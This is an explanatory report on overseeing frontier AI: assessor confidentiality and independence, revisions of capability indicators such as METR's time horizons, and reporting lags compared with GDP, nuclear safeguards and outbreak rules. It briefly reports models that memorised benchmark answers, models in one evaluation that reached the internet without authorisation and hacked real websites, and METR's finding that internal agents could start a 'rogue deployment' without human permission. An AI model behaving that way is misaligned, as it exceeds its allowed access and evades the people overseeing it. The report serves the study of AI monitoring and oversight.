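An assessor that has seen confidential material usually can't publish all of it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from information that is public to information that only a small group can see. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Staff also have a general rule: "Don't comment on labs based on non-public info."

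Rules like these are part of the reason developers give METR access. They also mean that METR's staff may know from confidential work that a public claim about a model is misleading, but be unable to say so. Outsiders may never hear about an assessment that didn't lead to a report, which would let a developer consult several assessors and publicize only the most favorable assessment, much as companies could with their ratings on Chatbot Arena. If assessors announced each assessment when it began, readers would at least know when a report was missing.

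Letting a developer redact a chip count or a description of a training method does less harm than letting it redact the assessor's verdict, because it gives the developer much less influence over what readers conclude. METR has been able to publish verdicts that developers would not have chosen, such as its criticism of Anthropic's February report on automated research.

Letting the assessor judge the redactions is one protection, because readers can then learn whether the missing passages matter from someone who has seen them. Anthropic gave METR the full text of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed both the company's argument and the redactions in the public version.

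But this works only for text the developer wrote and then removed. The February report on automated research relied heavily on test suites, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic summarized without publishing. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A company that never puts evidence in its report can therefore truthfully say it redacted very little. The assessor's terms should cover both redactions and omissions.

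Limits on what an assessor sees matter as much as limits on what it publishes. In a letter to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked whether the company had restricted any information for METR and Redwood's "independent audit". The question doesn't show that OpenAI had done so. The word "audit" may also be too strong. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explained that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR's work has since become much deeper, but METR still lacks an auditor's legal standing.

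A contract that protected publication would guarantee that the assessor could publish its overall conclusion, the requests the developer refused, and whether the redacted material changes the conclusion. The developer would have a fixed number of days to ask for cuts, and only for listed reasons such as security or trade secrets. If the two sides disagreed about a cut, a third party would decide. These terms would not require the developer to reveal how it trains its models.

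### California's licensed assessors

In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI assessors, both of which focus on the assessor's qualifications and conduct. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that assess the risks of AI models, by January 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has the necessary expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. It must also develop procedures for suspending an organization that breaks the rules.

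The assessed company may pay the organization at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes this year's report can still pay in full and hire someone else next year, and the same kind of influence distorted audits in Gujarat.

SB 813 also doesn't require developers to hire an assessor, and it gives assessors no right of access. Each organization proposes its own tests and methods when it applies for designation. A California State Assembly analysis describes a stronger earlier version, in which a new state commission would have written the standards for assessing AI models. The final law requires designated organizations to report funding changes every year. They may redact these reports, but must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full text for five years. The same redaction rule would be sensible for model assessments.

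The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, although they also may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Legislators may have weakened the rule because a year's ban could discourage the few people with the right skills from becoming auditors.

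MLex (2026) describes the California laws as a first step toward later audit requirements. If so, the order of the steps matters, because adding a license to the yearly outside audits that Illinois requires would give AI roughly the system Gujarat had before the experiment, in which audits were mandatory and companies chose and paid their own certified auditors.

A lenient report on a well-known model could damage an AI assessor's reputation, because there are few assessors, they publish under their own names, and other experts read their reports closely. Gujarat's auditors faced less of this risk because their reports went to a regulator that hardly read them. The deterrent would weaken for AI assessors if mandatory audits created dozens of firms writing confidential reports.

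### Assigning assessors without losing access

A system closer to the one that worked in Gujarat would charge developers a fee, put the money in a common fund and let a public body assign the assessors. Collecting the money is probably the easiest part, and New York's charge on large developers for its new state office could serve as a model.

The main practical objection is that there aren't enough assessors to assign. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the field still lacks sustainable funding. Its members are right about the shortage, though they also have an interest in controlling whom they let in. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, but if only three organizations can assess a frontier model, drawing one at random adds little.

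Few people would be needed, though. Keeping two and a half full-time people, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, at each of five developers all year would take about 12 people, roughly half of the 25 technical staff listed on METR's website. Twelve such people are hard to find today, but a steady income would help train more. A regulator could also rotate three assessors instead of selecting them at random, since much of the benefit may come from taking the choice away from the developer. A developer could object if, for example, the assigned assessor also advised a rival, and the regulator could publish the objection.

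Repeat checks would carry over to AI only in part. A second assessor could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests. If the first had falsified five results, the second would have about a 67% chance of rerunning at least one of them. The second assessor would need nearly the same version of the model and the exact instructions and scoring rules, and even then the results would vary somewhat by chance. Judgments, such as METR's estimate of how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, cannot be rerun, so paying assessors for accuracy would make sense only for measurements that someone else can repeat. For judgments, a regulator could ask two assessors to work from the same evidence and publish any disagreement.

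Whoever assigns the assessors must also be independent. In Gujarat, the researchers had no stake in how clean a plant looked. A government department that wants to attract AI companies, or depends on their models, would be a poor choice. The Greek case shows what can happen when a ministry controls numbers in which it has a stake.

The more serious objection is that an assessor can lose its access by being too independent. So far, criticism hasn't had this effect at Anthropic. METR published its critical review in May 2026, and in August the company gave it access for a much deeper assessment. This is encouraging, but it is only one company, at a time when it wanted to appear open, and readers can't see any criticism that an assessor softened to protect the relationship. Even an assessor that keeps its access learns less if employees answer questions slowly or answer only exactly what it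 asked.

Legal powers would solve part of this problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with the ability to run the models involved and analyze their training data. Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams quotes their proposal for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR.

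METR lacks the legal power to make developers admit it. A regulator could supply that power and rely on METR for expertise that a new agency would need years to build. Eurostat's use of its powers since 2010 suggests how this arrangement could preserve cooperation. Eurostat still relies on routine exchanges for its ordinary work with national statisticians, and it reserves special visits for cases where it has found a serious problem. A developer would have less to gain from shutting out a critical assessor if it knew that a regulator could force it to admit one.

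## How indicators are revised after publication

Even an assessor with full access and complete independence will have to revise some of its published figures. Data can arrive late, as when a company finishes a long test after the report is due. Someone may find a better method, or a mistake in the old one. The issuer may also change the scale, for example by choosing a new base year for a price index, which changes every past value even though the underlying prices are the same.

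Statisticians call each dated version of a series a vintage. The spring growth rate as it stood in July is one vintage, and the same rate as it stood in September is another. To judge a past decision fairly, one needs the vintage the decision-maker had.

### Measuring revisions

Suppose an office publishes how many points the best capability score rose each quarter, then issues a better estimate a year later.

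| Quarter | First estimate | Estimate a year later | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 4.8 | −1.2 |

The mean revision is the plain average of the last column:

(0.6 − 0.8 + 0.2 − 1.2) / 4 = −0.3

The mean absolute revision ignores the signs:

(0.6 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 1.2) / 4 = 0.7

The first number measures bias. This office's early figures are 0.3 points too high on average. The second measures how much a single early figure is likely to be revised, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

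An indicator's mean revision can differ greatly from its mean absolute revision. Gross domestic income, published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), measures the economy by adding up what people and companies earn. In an older study of the growth rate of gross domestic income, BEA reported mean revisions within 0.2 percentage points of zero but mean absolute revisions of 1.2 to 1.4 points, so the early figures had almost no bias but were still often wrong by more than a point.

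### The schedule for US GDP

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes three estimates of each quarter's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. The advance estimate comes out about 30 days after the quarter ends, the second after about 60 days and the third after about 90. BEA then updates its figures every fall and carries out a comprehensive update about every five years. The most complete sources, such as tax records, can take years to arrive, and BEA (2026) argues that waiting for them would make the estimate much less useful.

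BEA also makes different kinds of changes at different times. It says that the quarterly estimates mainly add new data, the annual updates revisit at least the past five years and bring in better methods, and major changes of definition mostly come in the comprehensive update. Users therefore know when the numbers may move because of a new definition rather than new information about the economy.

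BEA's *Spotlight on GDP Estimates* lists three successive estimates of GDP growth for the last quarter of 2020: 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%. Most revisions are about this small. BEA (2023) put the mean absolute revision at 0.5 percentage points from the first estimate to the second and 0.6 from the first to the third. For 2000 to 2024, the mean absolute revision from the first estimate to the third was 0.52 points, and BEA says revisions have more than halved since 2010–2014.

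Past revisions also let users estimate a margin of error for a new figure. BEA (2021) found that the revision from the first estimate to the second averaged +0.10 points for 1996 to 2018, with a standard deviation of 0.63 points. If revisions follow a bell curve, 90% of them fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, which is between −0.94 and +1.14 points. After a first estimate of 2.0%, the second would then have a 90% chance of falling between about 1.1% and 3.1%. No AI indicator has a long enough record of revisions for this calculation.

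Earlier versions of many economic series remain available after revision. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs an archive called ALFRED, where a user can enter a past date and see the series as they stood that day. The Philadelphia Fed keeps a similar collection for research.

### News or noise

Even a well-made first estimate can be followed by a large revision. In 1986 the economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro published a test that distinguishes revisions that add news from revisions that remove noise. A revision is news if the first estimate made the best use of the data available, because the change then reflects information that nobody had at the time. It removes noise if the first estimate was the true figure plus a measurement error.

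The test is to see whether the first estimate predicts its own revision:

revision = a + b × first estimate + error

If revisions are news, a and b are both zero. Otherwise the agency could have used the equation to correct its estimate before publishing it.

The invented office fails this test. Its high first estimates come down and its low ones go up, and the best-fitting line has a = 1.54 and b = −0.46. If its next first estimate were 7.0, the line would predict a revision of −1.7, so the office should have published about 5.3. (In practice, four quarters would be far too few to rely on.)

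Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to US gross national product, a close relative of GDP, mostly reflected new information. In earlier work with David Runkle, they had found that the first announcements of the US money supply behaved like noisy measurements instead. In 2005 Jon Faust, John Rogers and Jonathan Wright reported that revisions to US GDP were largely unpredictable, but that information available at the time could account for about half the variation in revisions in Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom.

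### Trends that change in hindsight

Some indicators change even when the data behind them stay the same. One is the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and its trend, which central banks use to judge whether the economy is overheating. In 2002 Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden used standard methods to estimate the US output gap at each point in the past, once with only the data available at the time and once with the full history. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself.

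Corrections to GDP data caused only a small part of the revisions. The main cause was that a trend is hardest to estimate at the end of the data. When growth slows, output may have dipped below an unchanged trend, or the trend itself may have slowed, and only later data can show which.

In 2011, Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found the same problem in the credit-to-GDP gap, an indicator designed to warn of banking crises. The gap measures how far lending, relative to the size of the economy, has risen above its trend. They found that US revisions were as large as the gap itself, again mostly because the estimated trend changed. Under international banking rules, regulators use the gap to guide how much extra capital they ask banks to hold. The guide starts at a gap of 2 percentage points and reaches its maximum, 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, at 10 points. A gap of 6 points would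 suggest 1.25%, or $12.5 billion for a bank with $1 trillion of such assets. If the gap were later revised to 2 points, the guide would have suggested no extra capital.

Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements defended the credit-to-GDP gap in 2014. They argued that a warning signal should be judged by whether the value available at the time predicted crises, and the gap had done so fairly well across many countries. This is a reasonable defense of using the gap as a warning signal, but not of using it to measure how excessive lending is.

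Claims that AI progress has recently accelerated also concern the most recent points in a trend. The bend in OpenAI's pretraining losses is estimated from a few 2026 models, so the next few models could change its estimated date or steepness even if OpenAI never revises a published loss.

### The payroll revisions of August 2025

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates each month how many jobs employers have added. It revises the figure in each of the next two months as late survey answers come in, and once a year it compares its totals with tax records that cover nearly all employers.

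On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figure for new jobs in May from 144,000 to 19,000 and its figure for June from 147,000 to 14,000. These revisions were unusually large, since the average revision to a month's figure is about 50,000. Hours later President Trump ordered the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, fired, claiming without evidence that the numbers were rigged. The commissioner doesn't calculate the estimates, and the revisions had come out on the usual schedule. William Beach, who held the post during Trump's first term, called the firing groundless.

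The revisions continued after the dismissal. In September, based on a preliminary comparison with tax records, the bureau announced that employers had about 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than it had estimated. The revision removed roughly half of the job growth it had reported for the preceding year.

The danger is that future heads of statistical offices will expect to lose their jobs over a large revision, which gives them a reason to delay it or spread it over several releases. McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the president could end it early, and in Greece a statistician faced prosecution even at a legally independent office. A team that measures AI progress inside a frontier developer has less protection than either of them. Its employer decides whether to publish a correction, and there is usually no schedule from which outsiders could tell that one is missing. A fixed date for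 revisions would help, because outsiders would notice if the company skipped it.

### How METR changed its past estimates

METR revised its published time horizons twice in early 2026. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks to the set used for the estimates. It also removed 15 tasks and updated 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The table shows the seven models for which METR listed both an old and a new estimate.

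| Model | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The mean revision is only +4%, but the mean absolute revision is 30%. More importantly for monitoring, the estimates for both of the oldest models fell and those for all the newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131.

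METR attributed this mainly to the change in tasks. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and it thinks the new ones come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The revision was therefore partly a change in the measuring scale. ErnestScribbler found that changing the analysis moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but changing the tasks moved it by 21% in this revision, so the first result is reassuring only when the set of tasks is fixed.

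METR had also switched to new software for running the tests. To separate the effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. With the new software, the horizon of o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the overall change. Economic statisticians similarly calculate an old and a new price index side by side for a while before dropping the old one.

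The second change, on March 3, corrected a mistake. METR's software had penalized steep curves when it fitted success against task length, which made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the 50% horizon for the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published on February 20 as about 14.5 hours, fell to about 12. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had risen from 289 minutes to 320 in January, and it fell to 293 in March.

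METR (2026) tested other reasonable methodological choices, and most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Adjusting for errors in the human times would lower it by perhaps 25% to 40%, though METR was very unsure of this figure. The horizon even fell, from 12 hours to 9, when METR counted Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, because a few failures on these easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed the 50% point outward.

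Most of these alternatives fall within METR's wide confidence intervals. But if most plausible corrections go in the same direction, a reader should expect the next one to do so too. By Mankiw and Shapiro's standard, given what METR already knew, the published figure for Opus 4.6 was probably too high and most of the 80% horizons were probably too low.

METR documents its revisions well. It shows versions 1.0 and 1.1 on the same page, with a dated log that includes the March correction, and it publishes the underlying data. But it doesn't always label which version a figure comes from. An FAQ answer on that page still lists GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the version 1.0 figure. Version 1.1 raised it to more than three and a half hours.

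The vintage matters even more for the doubling time, which also depends on the period measured. Version 1.1 gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. If METR uses the old estimates for models from before 2023, the doubling time since 2019 is about 196 days. Someone who compares one of these figures with the 3.6 months (about 110 days) reported for METR's harder November suite could conclude that progress has sped up or slowed down, depending on which figure they choose.

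### Why an old model's index score can move

Epoch AI fits all the scores in its capability index together, so new results for one model can change another's score. It warns that a model's score may shift slightly even when the model's own data have not changed.

The fixed scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150) can add to this, because they determine the size of a point. Suppose the raw estimates of ability are 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 3.0 for a newer model. The newer model's score is

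130 + 20 × 3.0 / 2.0 = 160

Now suppose new tests lower the raw estimate for GPT-5 to 1.8 and leave the other two alone. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, and the newer model rises to

130 + 20 × 3.0 / 1.8 = 163.3

The model gains more than three points on the index because of evidence about a different model. The leaders on the index have recently been about two points apart, though a change that affects the whole scale would not change their order.

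The set of benchmarks also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Overview* counted 41 in June 2026, and its *Included benchmarks* listed 59 by September. When Epoch AI has several results for the same model on the same benchmark, for instance at different levels of reasoning effort, it uses the highest. This captures the best a model can do, but an extra run can raise a model's result on a benchmark but never lower it. The results of models that people keep testing will therefore tend to rise, which is the kind of predictable revision that Mankiw and Shapiro's test is meant to detect.

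Epoch AI handled errors in one of its own tests more carefully, giving users advance notice, a reason and a new version number. The test, FrontierMath, is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that corrected scores would follow after human review. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

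When a model has only an old FrontierMath score, Epoch AI rescales it so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. Epoch estimates that 43% of the problems in the old version's first three tiers are faulty, so a score of 40% there becomes 0.40 / 0.57, or about 70%. This assumes that no model could get credit for a faulty problem.

### Withdrawn tests

SWE-bench Verified is a programming test made up of 500 real software bugs. A model solves one if its fix passes a set of hidden checks. OpenAI released this version of SWE-bench in August 2024, after engineers had screened 1,699 candidate problems, and developers widely reported their scores on it. OpenAI withdrew its support for the test in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

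Progress on the test had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the checks rejected correct fixes, for example for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the slowdown would be due more to the test than to the models.

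Models could pass some of the problems with faulty checks because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six percentage points to its score. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce an original fix or details of a problem's wording from memory. Faulty checks lowered scores and memorized answers raised them, by amounts that probably differed between models, so no simple rescaling can correct the series.

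OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but had to retract that advice as well within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. If no model could pass those tasks, scores could not exceed about 70%, yet the best models had reached 80.3%. Models must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks, and some of the faults made tasks easier. Engineers who reviewed the tasks complained most often that the checks were too limited and could let an incomplete solution pass.

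OpenAI explained both decisions in detail and published examples, but it alone decided when to stop reporting a test on which it competed. A company in that position could drop a test because its rivals had overtaken it. Readers can guard against this by asking the company to report both the old and the new test for at least one more model. Others may keep using a test after one company drops it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the test "Flawed", but the capability index still included it in September 2026.

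Corrections to a company's own reports are harder to track. Outsiders learned of the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's February risk report because METR published its review. California and New York require developers to publish changes to their safety frameworks, but not changes to individual test scores. A company can replace a number on its website, and readers will notice only if the company flags the change or someone has saved the old page.

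| Indicator | Are old figures kept? | Is there advance notice? | Does the issuer explain changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP | Yes, in public archives | Yes, on a fixed schedule | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Yes, both versions and the data | No fixed schedule | Yes, in detail |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Documentation covers the current fit | General warning that scores may shift | Method is public |
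| FrontierMath | Old version still listed | Yes, a month in 2026 | Yes, with error rates |
| OpenAI's SWE-bench scores | In earlier announcements | No | Yes, with audits |
| Company risk reports | Up to the company | Up to the company | Up to the company |

Outsiders could fill some of these gaps cheaply. The Philadelphia Fed's collection goes back to 1965 because researchers decades later copied the old figures from printed government publications. Anyone could start a similar archive for AI by saving the published index scores and company reports on the first day of every month.

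## How quickly a warning arrives

Revisions can correct a figure long after it first appears, which may be too late for a decision that depends on it. The reporting lag consists of five delays: from training to the first test, from the test to the company's report, from the report to an outside check, from the check to publication, and from publication to a decision.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best-documented recent case. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the report's publication date, and Bot Mutiny gives the dates of METR's work at Anthropic.

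| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trains and first tests the models | Not public | Unknown |
| Cut-off date for the risk report | July 15 | Unknown |
| METR starts work at Anthropic | August 12 | 28 |
| Anthropic publishes the report | August 14 | 2 |
| METR finishes its work | October 29 | 76 |
| METR publishes its review | November 5 | 7 |
| Anthropic announces new limits on how it uses its models | November 30 | 25 |

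METR's work took up more than half of these 138 days, but METR was also studying the pace of Anthropic's research. A narrower check can be quicker. For example, METR published its review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 on March 12, which was 29 days after the date of the report. The last delay is the hardest to interpret, because Anthropic knew its own data long before November and may have had other reasons for the new limits.

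Outsiders know least about the first two delays. A developer can test a model while it is still in training, so it may learn of an expected ability almost at once, but it can take much longer to notice something it isn't looking for. Mowshowitz points out that in one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

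Developers use models internally before releasing them, so anyone who has to wait for a release gets a warning months later. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. The first version had been on sale for seven months by then, so if Amodei meant that version, two to five months passed between training and release. OpenAI spent six months preparing GPT-4 for release. Anthropic intends to keep Model 2 for internal use, so the public may never be able to test it.

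Even after a release, outside measurements can take weeks. METR's log shows when it published each time horizon. METR published the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day of the model's release because it had tested the model in advance. It published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 after 15 days, Claude Opus 4.5 after 25, GPT-5.2 after 55 and Gemini 3 Pro after 77. METR also lists recent models it has no figure for, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

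### How much progress a delay hides

Whether a delay is acceptable depends on how fast the indicator is changing. If a quantity doubles every d days, a figure that is t days old understates it by a factor of

2^(t/d)

On the harder suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November, the best models' time horizon doubles about every 110 days. In METR's earlier trend, for 2019 to 2025, it doubled every 196 days.

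| Age of the figure | Understated by a factor of (doubling in 110 days) | Understated by a factor of (doubling in 196 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 30 days | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| 90 days | 1.76 | 1.37 |
| 113 days | 2.04 | 1.49 |
| 180 days | 3.11 | 1.89 |
| 365 days | 10.0 | 3.6 |

METR's review of the August report appeared 113 days after the report's cut-off date. At the faster pace, the best time horizon would have doubled in that time.

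A monitor can also use the formula to set a deadline. If the true value should never be more than 25% above the latest figure, the lag can be at most d × log₂(1.25). That is 35 days at the current pace, compared with 63 days at the old one. A law that fixes a reporting interval in days therefore becomes weaker whenever progress speeds up.

A capability index rises by points instead of doubling, so the progress hidden by a lag is the pace multiplied by the lag. Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points on Anthropic's index, AECI, with about a month of progress. At that pace, a lag of 113 days would hide about 5.6 points, which is more than the recent gap between the top models on Epoch AI's similar index.

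Both calculations assume smooth progress, but a short delay can matter much more if progress jumps. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated from index scores that the time horizon rose from about 12 hours to 87 in the two months between the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. That is a sevenfold increase, whereas a 110-day doubling time would produce less than a 1.5-fold increase. The estimate is probably too high, since the upper end of METR's interval for an early version of Mythos Preview was 55 hours. But even a rise to 55 hours would have been more than a fourfold increase.

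### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

The IAEA bases its detection goals on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into parts for a bomb. Its safeguards glossary lists these times (IAEA, 2022).

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same elements in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
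| The same elements in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA assumes that a state already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The agency may accept longer detection times for a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

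The goals don't fully follow the agency's own principle. A state could make bomb parts from plutonium metal in ten days, well before inspectors on a monthly schedule had to notice that the metal was missing. More frequent inspections would cost more and interrupt the plant more often. But the goals do vary by material, so inspectors check the most dangerous ones most often.

The comparable period for AI is the time a developer needs to turn a new model into a better successor. Current laws don't refer to it. California and New York set a default interval of three months between summaries of internal use, whether a company's latest model is a small update or a large advance.

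### The 24-hour rule for outbreaks

The first known patient with SARS, a severe respiratory disease, fell ill in the Chinese province of Guangdong in mid-November 2002. International rules at the time required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China sent its first official report to the World Health Organization (WHO) on February 11, 2003, about 87 days after that patient fell ill. Ten days after the report, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The WHO issued a global alert on March 12, during an outbreak that killed 774 people in total.

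Governments responded by adopting new International Health Regulations in 2005. A state must now assess an unusual event within 48 hours. It then has 24 hours to notify the WHO if the event might become an international emergency. An event meets that test if it satisfies at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The WHO can also act on press reports and other unofficial information. It asks the government to confirm such information, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours.

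In the COVID-19 outbreak, the unofficial route worked better than the notification rule. On December 31, 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website. The WHO asked for confirmation the next day, and Chinese officials answered on January 3. The WHO learned of the outbreak about a month after the first known patients fell ill, far sooner than with SARS.

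Most of the delay came later. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but nobody published a sequence until January 11. The authorities confirmed on January 20 that the disease was spreading between people. The WHO's emergency committee was divided when it met on January 22 and 23, and the WHO did not declare an emergency until January 30. Many governments took little action until March. Early studies found that cases in Wuhan were doubling about once a week. At that rate, the outbreak would have grown about tenfold between December 31 and January 23, when China sealed off the city.

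A 24-hour deadline for the first notice did little to speed up these later steps. The 24 hours also began only once the Chinese authorities had assessed the event, and a government that expects travel bans and lost trade has a reason to assess slowly. AI developers can have similar reasons to delay. The rule on unofficial information would be easy to copy. A regulator that heard about a powerful unreleased model from an employee or a journalist could ask the company to confirm the report, and the company would have to answer within a day or two.

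### Speed against accuracy

Checking more often also produces more false alarms. Suppose inspectors balance a plant's plutonium accounts once a year, and the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. If they raise an alarm whenever more than 3.3 kilograms seem to be missing, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. With twelve equally imprecise checks, they would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Getting back to 5% would mean raising the limit to about 5.3 kilograms, and they would then miss more real losses.

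The IAEA has debated the trade-off between the speed and sensitivity of detection for decades. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) described wide disagreement over which to improve. Many member states had come to care more about assurance that nothing was missing than about deterring theft through early detection. The Washington think tank FDD (2017) notes that in practice the agency gives more weight to whether a significant quantity is missing over the accounting period, usually a year, than to its timeliness goals.

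For AI, the lag formula lets us compare an error with a delay. METR's first time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which it corrected after 11 days, was about 21% too high. At the current doubling time, an accurate figure becomes just as misleading after 30 days, because by then it is too low. So METR was right to publish quickly if a full check would have taken more than a month.

The uncertainty remaining after the correction was much larger. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, 5.5 times the estimate, and a time horizon that doubles every 110 days takes about nine months to grow that much. For this indicator, building harder tasks was more useful than getting results a few weeks sooner.

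The usual solution is to publish a provisional figure quickly and a checked one later, as the US does with GDP. A developer could send a regulator its automated test results within a week of first internal use, marked as provisional, and follow them with a full report that an assessor had checked. The provisional figure would be enough to justify small steps, such as starting closer tests, but a regulator would want the checked figure before taking larger ones. The main risk is that people remember the first number and overlook the correction, so it's safer to keep provisional results confidential until someone has checked them.

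### Reports by calendar

Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE, and the wait between reports adds to the lag. If a company reports every 90 days and needs 30 days to write each report, outsiders learn of a change after 75 days on average and 120 at worst. If it reports every 180 days, they learn of a change after 120 days on average and 210 at worst. In 210 days, the best time horizon would have nearly quadrupled.

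As with revisions, a fixed date makes a missing report easy to notice. It also keeps a company from waiting for a favorable moment to publish, although the company can start using a new model the day after the cut-off.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as they stood between February 16 and March 16, whether or not they were about to release anything. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make such a deployment very hard to stop, but it expected this to change substantially within months. METR only tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, so its conclusion could have been out of date well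 before the next assessment.

The companies could also leave the exercise without public notice until they approved the use of their non-public information. That removes the main advantage of a calendar, because readers can't notice a missing report from a company they never knew was taking part.

### Reports triggered by an event

A report triggered by a specific event can catch a jump in capabilities that falls between two regular reports. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report came out on May 8, a month after Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had been required to report when its staff first used the new model, the warning would have come earlier. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier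 model or deploying one internally.

A trigger based on events needs a definition of a new model, which is hard to write when a company keeps retraining the same one. A trigger based on scores avoids that problem but depends on the choice of test. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos Preview on AECI, a gain that few people would find alarming, but it scored eight percentage points higher on Anthropic's test of whether a model can substitute for its researchers.

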